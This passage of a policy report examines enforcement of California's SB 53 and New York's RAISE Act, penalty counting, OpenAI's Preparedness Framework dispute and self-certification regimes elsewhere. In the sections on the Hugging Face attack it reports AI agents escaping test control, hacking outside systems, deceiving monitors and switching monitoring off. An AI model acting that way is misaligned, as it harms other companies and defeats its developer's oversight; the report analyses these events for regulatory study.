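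False statements are harder to count, because a company may repeat one many times. California courts have dealt with this problem for decades under two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law, which also set penalties "for each violation" without specifying how to count violations. The legal scholar Tushnet (2012), summarizing one such case, writes that the count depends on the type of violation, the number of victims and how often the company repeated the conduct.

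This method can produce penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the state had sued over misleading instructions and marketing for surgical mesh implants. The trial court counted each deceptive communication separately, found 275,195 violations and imposed $1,250 for each, a total of nearly $344 million. The California Court of Appeal accepted that way of counting but removed nearly $42 million for conversations and events because the state had no evidence of what the company's representatives had said. The remaining $302 million became final when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month* reported.

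The same method would give absurd results under SB 53. If 20,000 people read a false sentence in a transparency report and each reader counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $20 billion. A court would more likely treat the report as one violation, and perhaps add another for each press release or customer letter that repeated the claim. The Constitution also limits excessive penalties. *Quantifying Violations* (2021), a Sedona Conference Journal article about data-protection laws, compares counting violations by consumer, by piece of personal information and by day, and treats due process as a limit on these counts.

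### The gap for smaller developers

Both penalty clauses name only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no penalties for false statements or missing documents. Counsel Stack's 2026 copy of California's codified clause, *California § 22757.15*, has the same wording as the bill. The start-up that made up an expert review has therefore broken the law in both states but risks no penalty under either act.

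Section 1427 of New York's act covers both false-statement rules when a large developer breaks them. Davis Polk says the act has no enforcement against "frontier developers" for false statements about catastrophic risk, which is right for smaller developers but too broad for large ones.

The gap is even harder to justify for false statements than for missing documents, because a company doesn't need staff or money to avoid claiming an expert review that never happened.

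A large developer can't use the gap by calling itself small, since the penalty depends on its actual revenue. Timing can matter, though, because the penalty clauses seem to require that the developer was large when it made the statement. A developer that makes a false claim in December 2026 and becomes large on 1 January 2027 might therefore avoid the penalty. But if the claim is still on its website in January, an attorney general could argue that the developer is still making it.

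### Which other laws punish false claims?

Both acts leave existing remedies in place, so an attorney general can use older laws against a developer of any size. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* lists a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, and the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue. The False Advertising Law allows another $2,500, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*. A court can impose both penalties for the same statement.

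The ban on "unlawful" practices could close much of the gap in SB 53. It lets the state treat a breach of another law as unfair competition, so a small developer could face a penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that another statute blocks such a claim only if it actually bars the claim or permits the conduct. SB 53 doesn't clearly do either, though the developer would object that legislators had chosen not to penalize it.

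A developer might also argue that statements about its safety practices aren't advertising. Nike made a similar argument about its public statements on conditions in its suppliers' factories, but the California Supreme Court ruled in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that the statements were commercial speech and that the state's consumer laws could apply to them.

California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law have low penalties per violation, but there can be many more violations than under SB 53. If a developer emailed a false safety claim to 20,000 customers, the maximum penalty would be $50 million under the Unfair Competition Law, or $100 million under both laws combined. SB 53's maximum for the same claim might be $1 million.

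Courts often impose far less than the maximum penalty. Tushnet (2024), in *Cal. appeals court affirms use of statistical sampling*, describes a case against the online college Ashford University and its parent company. The state's expert took a random sample of 2,234 phone calls, and the trial court concluded that the defendants had made 1,243,099 misleading calls. At $2,500 each, the penalty could have been $3.1 billion, but the court imposed about $22 million, or $18 a call.

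The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state seek an injunction against anyone who engages in unfair competition, a power cited in the California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Hyundai*. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, but an injunction could order a developer to publish its missing framework. The state has four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which matters if nobody discovers a misclassification until long after it began.

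New York strengthened its equivalent law on 17 February 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), the Attorney General can now sue over deceptive practices even if they aren't aimed at consumers. A false safety claim in a contract negotiation with a bank could therefore qualify. The Attorney General must normally give the company notice and five business days to respond before suing.

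The penalty is up to $5,000 per violation, according to FindLaw's *GBS § 350-d. Civil penalty*, but restitution could cost more. If hospitals paid a developer $30 million because it falsely claimed that outside experts had tested its model, a court could order the developer to return the money. Injured customers can also sue for deception under this law, although the RAISE Act gives them no right to sue over a breach of that act.

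A developer that is raising money could face its largest liability under securities law. Federal Rule 10b-5 bans materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including private companies' shares. Suppose a laboratory raises $2 billion after telling investors that it falls outside both AI laws, although its lawyers have warned that it doesn't. The Securities and Exchange Commission could seek a penalty of a little over $1 million per violation in the most serious cases, or the amount the company gained if that is larger. Investors who lost money could also sue.

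Rule 10b-5 requires proof that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, so an honest misclassification wouldn't be enough. The Martin Act, New York's securities-fraud law, doesn't require the state's Attorney General to prove intent in a civil case. But securities law protects investors, so it would be of little use against a developer that misled the public but not its investors.

### Are the penalties large enough to deter?

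Legislators in both states considered much larger penalties. California's bill had a maximum of $10 million until the amendments of September 2025, which also added the good-faith exception. The Assembly committee called the amended bill "much more lenient" than the vetoed SB 1047. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a training run that cost $140 million, the maximum would have been $14 million, or $42 million for a repeat offense.

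New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster notes. Under the old limits, the four violations in the earlier example could have cost $100 million, a fifth of the smaller developer's revenue.

The current penalties may not give a developer enough financial reason to comply. Suppose meeting a large developer's duties costs $2 million a year and ignoring them risks California's $4 million maximum penalty. Ignoring them is cheaper unless the developer expects at least a 50% chance of paying the full penalty. The actual chance could be well below 50%, because violations near the thresholds are hard to detect and courts can impose less than the maximum.

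That comparison is incomplete, since a developer that loses in court and pays the penalty must still write the framework. It may also face consumer-protection claims and lose customers' trust. A big company that sells to banks and governments might worry more about a judgment that it lied about safety than about the fine. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's floor analysis, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would create "a level playing field", because without it developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. This suggests that some developers see a benefit in the rules regardless of the size of the penalty.

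The cost of enforcement makes small cases less attractive to the state. The same analysis estimates that California's Department of Justice may spend at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hires staff to enforce SB 53. The 2024 law on AI-generated content lets a successful government plaintiff recover its legal costs, but SB 53 has no such provision for the Attorney General. A case against a company that made an honest mistake might therefore cost the state more than it brought in.

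The fixed maximum matters most to a developer with revenue just above $500 million and least to the biggest developers, whose models most concerned the legislators. A penalty based on revenue would reduce that difference. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

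New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would instead impose daily fines, which PYMNTS puts at $3 million. If those fines applied to a missing framework, a developer that went a year without one could owe about $1.1 billion, and courts would no longer have to decide whether each day counts as a separate violation.

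## Has any developer been accused of breaking these laws?

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. In November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents, but according to news reports, the case is based on older laws. As of mid-November 2026, no lawsuit, settlement or confirmed investigation under SB 53's penalty clause was publicly known. No developer could have broken the RAISE Act yet, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

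Both disputes show how SB 53 works when outsiders suspect that a covered developer hasn't kept its published commitments. They don't test whether a developer classified itself correctly, because OpenAI accepts that the law covers it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations.

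Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that the rating required safeguards OpenAI didn't appear to have. The claim depends on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

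OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The company said its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

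Nolan describes a public accusation and doesn't mention a formal complaint to California Attorney General Bonta. His office told her that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

### Which reading fits the framework?

The table lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that a model with both abilities could get around its controls. The safeguards column has no such condition, so read literally, a High rating is enough to require the safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave the same reading in April 2025, ten months before the dispute.

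OpenAI's best argument is that safeguards against a model acting alone for long may be pointless if the model can't do that. The table's safeguards are meant to reduce the risks in the next column, and the only one of those risks that involves a misaligned model depends on autonomy. The framework also tells staff to identify the plausible ways harm could happen and then choose safeguards for them, and it calls the entries in the safeguards column "guidelines".

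Another part of the framework weakens that argument. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. So for a model with little autonomy, OpenAI could have met the requirement by writing a safeguards report that made that case. If low autonomy removed the requirement, OpenAI would have had less reason to include the claim.

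The report would have been hard to write, though. According to the system card, OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its monitoring of internal use didn't work in real time, and the company said this monitoring wasn't adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, according to the card. That progress weakens OpenAI's conclusion, though it doesn't prove that the model could run an attack without direction.

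OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate an attack from start to finish, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. The framework's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no human directs, so a company that can't rule out one ability will struggle to rule out the other.

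The Midas Project has the better argument on the text, but the Attorney General would also have to prove that OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale. The table's requirement applies to that kind of use, not to a public release, and the table doesn't define "large-scale". The system card describes monitoring of all internal Codex use through the company's standard tools. This suggests wide use, but the card doesn't give the number of employees who had the new model.

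The Attorney General would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the one SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February. OpenAI did not publish its SB 53 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, until 28 May. If OpenAI had designated no other document before then, either the Preparedness Framework filled that role or OpenAI had no SB 53 framework, which would also have been a violation. The Preparedness Framework is an imperfect fit because it defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people or $1 billion.

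No court has decided how to read an ambiguous framework under SB 53. In contract cases, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would help the Attorney General here. OpenAI could reply that a state shouldn't punish a company for choosing one of two reasonable readings. OpenAI could have avoided most of this risk by changing the table before the release, since SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new text and the reasons for the change.

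### Were the 2026 incidents reportable?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised the separate question of whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other companies' systems during tests, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

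Most of these events probably weren't critical safety incidents as SB 53 defines them. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, and news accounts of the attack describe no injuries and no damage near $1 billion. So an agent could copy a company's entire customer database, and its developer wouldn't have to report it under those three definitions.

The fourth kind is a model's deception of its own developer. The statute excludes such deception only in tests designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, but the exclusion wouldn't apply if OpenAI designed that test to measure something else, such as skill at hacking. Regulatory Oversight (2025) summarizes the fourth kind as deception "outside of testing", which would exclude the attack whatever the test was designed to measure.

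It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI, since a model can break out of a testing environment without misleading anyone. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehavior and try to deceive monitors, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

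If an agent did that during ordinary work, the event would fit the fourth definition better than the July attack does. The Attorney General would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", which might help show that risk.

OpenAI announced the July attack on 21 July, so it had discovered the attack by then. If the attack was reportable, OpenAI had to report it to OES by 5 August at the latest, and a public announcement would not have replaced that report. Nobody outside the company and the state can check whether OpenAI filed one, because these reports are exempt from public-records requests.

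According to Goodwin (2025), a report must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The developer must judge whether the incident qualifies before it files, so it controls this decision too, at least at first. OES also accepts reports from the public, so Hugging Face itself could have reported the attack.

### Did OpenAI's statements match its conduct?

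The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta's office alleges OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. A promise to supervise dangerous models constantly is a statement about managing risk, so SB 53's ban on misleading statements could apply if the risk was catastrophic. A company that ignored warnings couldn't easily claim good faith, and one that honestly missed them would still have to show that its statement was reasonable.

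OpenAI's statements about monitoring are harder to judge. In August 2026, the company described monitoring Astra, a newer model, whenever it acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI said the monitors would trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. The October disclosure showed that some internal agents could switch monitoring off.

This doesn't prove that the August statement was misleading, because those agents may have used a different model, or OpenAI may have found the weakness only later. An attorney general would need internal messages or test results showing what the company knew in August.

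### The state's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers generally to the industry's compliance with California laws and mentions new laws on companion chatbots and AI toys, but not SB 53.

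The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. IBTimes UK describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which means conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Neither the Associated Press account nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions a claim under SB 53, but the state could rely on a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice in its Unfair Competition Law claim.

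The older laws suit the case better in some ways. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to show that any incident met SB 53's definitions.

The fines might be smaller than those under SB 53. At $2,500 per violation, 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants would come to $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately.

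OpenAI told Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. But the complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, subpoenas to one of the world's best-known AI companies produced little in about seven weeks. An attorney general who wanted a less prominent laboratory's training logs might wait just as long.

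Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that a public-interest law nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the attack on 29 September. The nonprofit can't recover SB 53's penalties through that suit.

### Why is there no known case under SB 53?

Developers may simply have complied, because SB 53 is easy to follow in many respects. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained to Nolan about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives some reason to doubt that every covered developer has met even that standard.

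Confidentiality may also hide enforcement. Bonta's office could have examined the February complaint and accepted OpenAI's reading, or it could still be investigating. ZwillGen notes that OES's annual reports on critical safety incidents begin only from 1 January 2027 and will contain anonymized, aggregated information. Even a total could be useful, because zero incident reports to OES for 2026 would suggest that developers had decided none of that year's escapes met the definition, or had failed to report those that did.

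A lack of resources could explain why the state has not acted against smaller companies. It is a weaker explanation for inaction against OpenAI, since the state had enough lawyers to bring a large case against that company.

The most likely obstacle with misclassified developers is detecting them. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI because OpenAI had published both a framework and a candid system card. The Hugging Face attack came to light partly because Hugging Face itself noticed it, and AWP reports that it did so before OpenAI. A misclassified developer may have published neither document, so a lack of accusations against a company is only weak evidence that it has classified itself correctly.

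### What do reviews of the first year conclude?

In an October 2026 report supporting mandatory transparency, AEI notes that Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law. ARI quotes Governor Newsom as saying that California's law "does a little, not enough".

Ziosi and her co-authors observed in November 2026 that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, including models gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. They want California to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents and to decide how officials should sort through it.

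The Hugging Face attack supports the first of those recommendations. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days, and it is still unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to tell the state. The legislature could settle that for future cases by requiring a report whenever a frontier model enters an outside system without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

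## How has self-certification worked in other industries?

Regulators often rely on companies to say whether a law covers them and, if it does, to certify that they comply.

A false certification is easier for a regulator to check than a company's wrong decision that a law doesn't cover it. An insurer that falsely certifies its cybersecurity gives the regulator a dated document signed by an executive, which an investigator can later compare with the facts. A company that wrongly decides it isn't covered usually files nothing, so the regulator has no document to check and may never have heard of the company.

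SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave each developer to determine whether it is covered, and neither law requires large developers to certify their compliance every year.

Companies decide for themselves whether they are covered by California's data broker register and climate-disclosure laws, and by the federal rule on food ingredients. They certify their own compliance under New York's cybersecurity regulation and the agreements for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. The cybersecurity regulation is especially relevant because the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which houses DIGIT, enforces it.

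### How does California find unregistered data brokers?

California's Delete Act applies to businesses that knowingly collect and sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. According to the National Law Review, a business that did this in one year must register by 31 January of the next and pay a fee. Each company decides whether it meets the definition, and if it decides it doesn't, it doesn't have to file anything. New York's AI registration works the same way.

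The regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), looks for data brokers that haven't registered. It ran an investigative sweep in 2024 and set up a Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force in November 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *CalPrivacy Announces $45,000 Fine Against Data Broker for Delete Act Violations*. By August 2026, it had brought more than a dozen actions against unregistered brokers (CalPrivacy, 2026).

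The fine is $200 for each day that a broker fails to register. PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists* applies that rate to Datamasters, which was unregistered from 1 February to 13 September 2025. Counting both dates, that is 225 days, or $45,000.

The same arithmetic roughly shows how long other brokers went unregistered. SalesIntel Research's $36,400 fine, which CalPrivacy announced in September 2026, equals 182 days at the full rate. Cybba's $52,400 fine, reported by Paul Weiss, equals 262 days, and Accurate Append's $55,400 fine, reported by the National Law Review, equals 277. If those companies paid the full rate, each went unregistered for between six and ten months, even though the regulator was actively searching.

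National Public Data, a Florida data broker, was missing from the public register for more than 230 days. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Florida Data Broker Fined $46,000 by California Privacy Watchdog* (2025) reports that the company registered only after CalPrivacy's investigators contacted it.

Some of the companies missing from the registry were large and well known. CalPrivacy fined S&P Global, the credit-rating and financial-data company, $62,600 for missing the January 2025 deadline. Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown* attributes the lapse to an administrative error. S&P Global takes in about $14 billion a year, or the amount of the fine in under three minutes. If a company with so many lawyers can forget to register, an AI developer could do the same without intending to hide.

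An investigation into a missing registration can also expose other violations. LocateSmarter, an Iowa data broker, registered late, and CalPrivacy alleged that it had demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out of data sales. It paid $116,490 for both.

Brokers also owe a fine under the Delete Act for each day that incorrect information appears in the register, as CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) warns. New York's wording doesn't make clear when DIGIT's daily fine for false information starts. California's practice doesn't bind New York, but it shows that a regulator can start such a penalty on the day the error appears.

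Data brokers are fairly easy to spot because they have to advertise. SalesIntel offers customers more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers, so an investigator can tell from its sales material that it is probably a broker. AI developers advertise too, but a chatbot's sales page doesn't show how many operations went into training the model or how much revenue the developer's affiliates had.

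CalPrivacy's cases don't show how many unregistered brokers it has missed. A dozen cases could mean that nearly everyone registers, or that it has found only the most visible offenders.

### What happened when California listed the companies itself?

California's climate-disclosure laws also use revenue to decide who is covered. SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and take in more than $1 billion a year to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions starting in 2026, according to Debevoise's *CARB Publishes Preliminary List of SB 253 and SB 261 Covered Entities* (2025). SB 261 requires a report on climate-related financial risks every two years, and its revenue threshold is $500 million, the same as in SB 53.

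Each company must determine for itself whether it is covered. SB 253 requires companies to have an outside firm check their emissions figures, but neither law requires anyone to check a company's conclusion that it is exempt.

In September 2025 the regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), published a draft list of the companies it thought were covered, which neither state has done for AI developers. Mondaq's *CARB Publishes Preliminary List of Companies* describes how CARB matched the state's business registry against revenue data from Dun & Bradstreet, a commercial data company. CARB also applied draft definitions of "revenue" and "doing business in California". A company was doing business in California if it was organized or based in the state or had sales there above approximately $735,000, according to Crowell & Moring's *CARB Issues Preliminary List of Entities Covered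 by California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

The list had 4,160 entries and many mistakes. Katten's *CARB Releases Preliminary List of Covered Entities* found more than 1,000 duplicates, so the list named fewer than 3,160 separate companies. Some companies were listed once as subject to both laws and again as subject to SB 261 alone. The list also included many nonprofits, although CARB had proposed excluding them.

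CARB prepared the list to help design the fees that covered companies would pay, and did not present it as a ruling on which companies are covered. Deloitte's *CARB Releases Preliminary List of Reporting/Covered Entities* (2025) warns companies not to rely on the list alone. Davis Polk's *CARB issues preliminary list* adds that it isn't exhaustive and advises companies to keep assessing themselves.

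Even so, the list gave some companies a reason to explain themselves that they would not otherwise have had. Hogan Lovells advises a listed company that doesn't meet the tests to be ready to tell CARB why. A company that CARB missed must still report if it meets the tests.

CARB also issued a survey through which companies could send corrections, announced in its *Preliminary List of Reporting/Covered Entities and Stakeholder Survey* (2025). This was a sensible way to remove companies that didn't belong, but it probably worked less well for adding missing ones, because a company that wants to avoid reporting has no reason to tell CARB it was left out.

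So far the list is more instructive than the enforcement record. The first SB 253 reports weren't due until 2026, and CARB had said it wouldn't penalize incomplete first reports from companies that made a good-faith effort. A federal appeals court blocked enforcement of SB 261 in November 2025 while it considered a challenge to the law. Maximum penalties are $500,000 a year under SB 253 and $50,000 under SB 261.

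For AI developers, CARB's method could help with only one of the two coverage tests, the one based on revenue. A state can buy revenue data, but no company sells a comparable database of training runs. Even the revenue figures are often estimates when the company is private.

### Food ingredients that the regulator never hears about

The oldest of these arrangements dates from 1958, when Congress required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve food additives before companies could sell them. Congress exempted substances that experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* gives salt and vinegar as examples of what legislators meant to exempt.

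A company can decide for itself that its ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). That is a decision about coverage, because it takes the ingredient out of the approval process. The company may tell FDA but doesn't have to.

Many do tell it. The economic analysis in FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* counts 1,309 notices that the agency accepted for review between 1998 and March 2025. It had finished with 1,215 of them:

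| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 961 | 79% |
| FDA stopped its review at the company's request | 231 | 19% |
| FDA found an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion | 23 | 2% |

About one notice in five therefore ended without FDA's acceptance. A company may withdraw a notice for harmless reasons, such as to add data and resubmit. But the companies that filed notices had chosen to show FDA their evidence, and those that didn't file probably had weaker cases on average.

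FDA does not know how many substances companies have put on the market without notifying it, but assumes the number is between 1,000 and 3,000. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study that used industry interviews, and the upper one is FDA's own assumption. Within that range, FDA has received notices for 30% to 57% of the total, counting both notified and unnotified substances. FDA also estimates that about 1,028 firms made these decisions, by assuming that firms that sent no notices resemble the 673 that did.

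*Food Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that FDA generally had no information about decisions that companies hadn't reported. FDA had neither told companies how to document those decisions nor monitored whether they made them properly. Outside complaints didn't make up for this lack of oversight, since FDA had decided only one of the 11 petitions about GRAS substances that it received between 2004 and 2008.

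GAO recommended that FDA require companies to report at least the identity and intended uses of each substance, and that recommendation is still open sixteen years later. GAO also recommended random audits "or some other means" of checking companies' decisions. It closed that recommendation after FDA published guidance on documentation in 2017, although the guidance did not set up audits of companies' records.

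Outsiders have found some of the unreported substances. In March 2026 the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organization, published a list of 111, of which 49 were in thousands of products. Henderson (2026) reports that the group's researchers used company press releases, trade publications and public databases. Ingredient makers announce their GRAS conclusions because food manufacturers want to know they can legally use the ingredient. An AI developer has less reason to announce that it has decided a safety law doesn't apply to it.

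The flavoring industry has gone further by using a shared panel of experts. The panel has evaluated 3,016 substances, and 1,740 of them are on the market based on its conclusions. Unlike a single company's private decision, the panel's work leaves a public record, but the panel belongs to an association of the companies whose products it reviews.

In August 2026 HHS, FDA's parent department, announced a proposal to make notices mandatory, and FDA is taking comments until 9 December 2026. The change would be modest, because companies could still sell an ingredient before sending a notice and while FDA reviews it. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* notes that a temporary streamlined process would let companies report ingredients already on sale without submitting their safety data at the outset.

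The proposed consequence for not filing a notice is also mild. In *A Regulatory Mirage*, a critique for Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) point out that FDA would treat a missing notice only as a factor in deciding which substances to review. They conclude that disclosure would remain "essentially voluntary" for ingredients already in use. That may be slightly too harsh, since a big food company might insist that its suppliers file notices. But a supplier that expected FDA to find its evidence weak would still have good reason not to file.

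FDA may lack the power to require notices. In 2016 the agency said it lacked express authority to do so, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a significant legal challenge to such a requirement. DIGIT would face a similar objection if it demanded notices from developers that consider themselves exempt.

### Cybersecurity certificates in New York

DFS's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, applies to the banks, insurers and other financial companies that the department licenses. Coverage is seldom in doubt, because DFS issued the licenses. But the department takes compliance partly on trust. By 15 April each year, every covered company must certify that it complied in the previous calendar year.

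Since DFS amended the regulation in 2023, the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign the certification. They must have data and documents "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance, as quoted in the National Law Review. A company that can't certify must file a written acknowledgment of its failings. Because every company must file one or the other, the department knows which companies haven't filed.

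DFS has punished false certifications for several years. In 2021, National Securities Corporation paid $3 million under an order that faulted it for a false annual certification for 2018, two unreported security incidents and weak login protection. Alston & Bird describes the order as the first to fault a company specifically for a false annual certification.

First Unum and Paul Revere, two related insurers, paid $1.8 million soon afterwards. The regulation required multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. First Unum had it in place by the time of its second incident, but a configuration error let some users bypass it, and the company certified compliance anyway. Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities Take Your Annual Certifications Seriously* says that many people at large organizations would find such a mistake understandable, but the department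 won't tolerate what it sees as a false certification.

*Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* reports more recent penalties of $2 million against Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, and $19 million in total against eight car insurers. In April 2026 two Delta Dental companies agreed to pay $2.25 million, according to New York DFS's *Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow Secures $2.25 Million Cybersecurity Settlement with Delta Dental* (2026). These penalties were for a range of security failures, so their totals don't measure how often companies file false certificates.

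The department fines small companies too. Order Express paid $250,000 for inadequately assessing its cybersecurity risks. Its revenue was below $7.5 million, so Data Protection Report's *NYDFS Levies $250,000 Fine on Licensee for Inadequate Cyber Risk Assessment* (2026) calculates that the fine was at least about 3.3% of revenue. For an AI developer with $500 million in revenue, the same share would be almost $17 million, whereas the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

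DFS rarely found the problem from the certificates. Most of these cases began with a security incident, after which DFS investigated and compared its findings with what the company had certified. Pillsbury describes a company that had filed every certificate on time but had no policy for deleting old email, so a hacker who got into one mailbox could read more than 100,000 messages.

The Residential Mortgage Services case shows why the department's power to inspect matters. In 2019, an employee approved a hacker's login to her email account. The company blocked the hacker, took no further action and certified in 2020 that it had complied throughout the previous year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*. DFS learned of the breach during a routine examination and might not otherwise have discovered that the certificate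 was false.

The certificate is still useful. It makes two named people ask whether the company complies, and if they conceal a security failure, the concealment is a second violation. It may also make the first violation easier to prove, because the company must keep the evidence behind its certificate for five years.

DFS can draw on this experience under the RAISE Act, but the act doesn't require AI developers to file yearly certificates, and it doesn't give DFS the power to examine them as it examines insurers.

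### False claims about transatlantic data transfers

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. Since 2000, the United States and the European Union have made three successive agreements that let American companies receive such data if they promise to follow certain privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck down the first, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020, mainly because of US government surveillance. The third, the Data Privacy Framework, began in 2023.

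A company joins voluntarily by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that it follows the principles, and must renew the certification every year. The department publishes a list of participants. If a company breaks its promise or falsely claims to participate, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat that as a deceptive business practice.

The FTC brought 39 enforcement actions under Safe Harbor and, in 2017, its first three under Privacy Shield, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges*. All three companies had claimed to participate without completing certification. Four more companies settled similar allegations in September 2018 (Willkie, *False Privacy Shield Framework certification claims settled*, 2018), and another five did in September 2019 (PubKGroup, *FTC Settles Enforcement Actions Relating to Privacy Shield Certifications*). In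 total, the FTC brought at least 51 actions in almost 20 years, during which thousands of companies certified.

The Privacy Shield cases were easy to prove. The FTC's *Trueface.ai, In the Matter of*, for example, concerns a company that falsely claimed to be certified. To catch such a company, an investigator only has to check its privacy policy against the Commerce Department's list.

That check doesn't show whether a company on the list protects anyone's data. An investigator would need access to the company's systems to find out, which takes far more work. Enforcement figures can therefore look respectable even when most of the cases concern paperwork.

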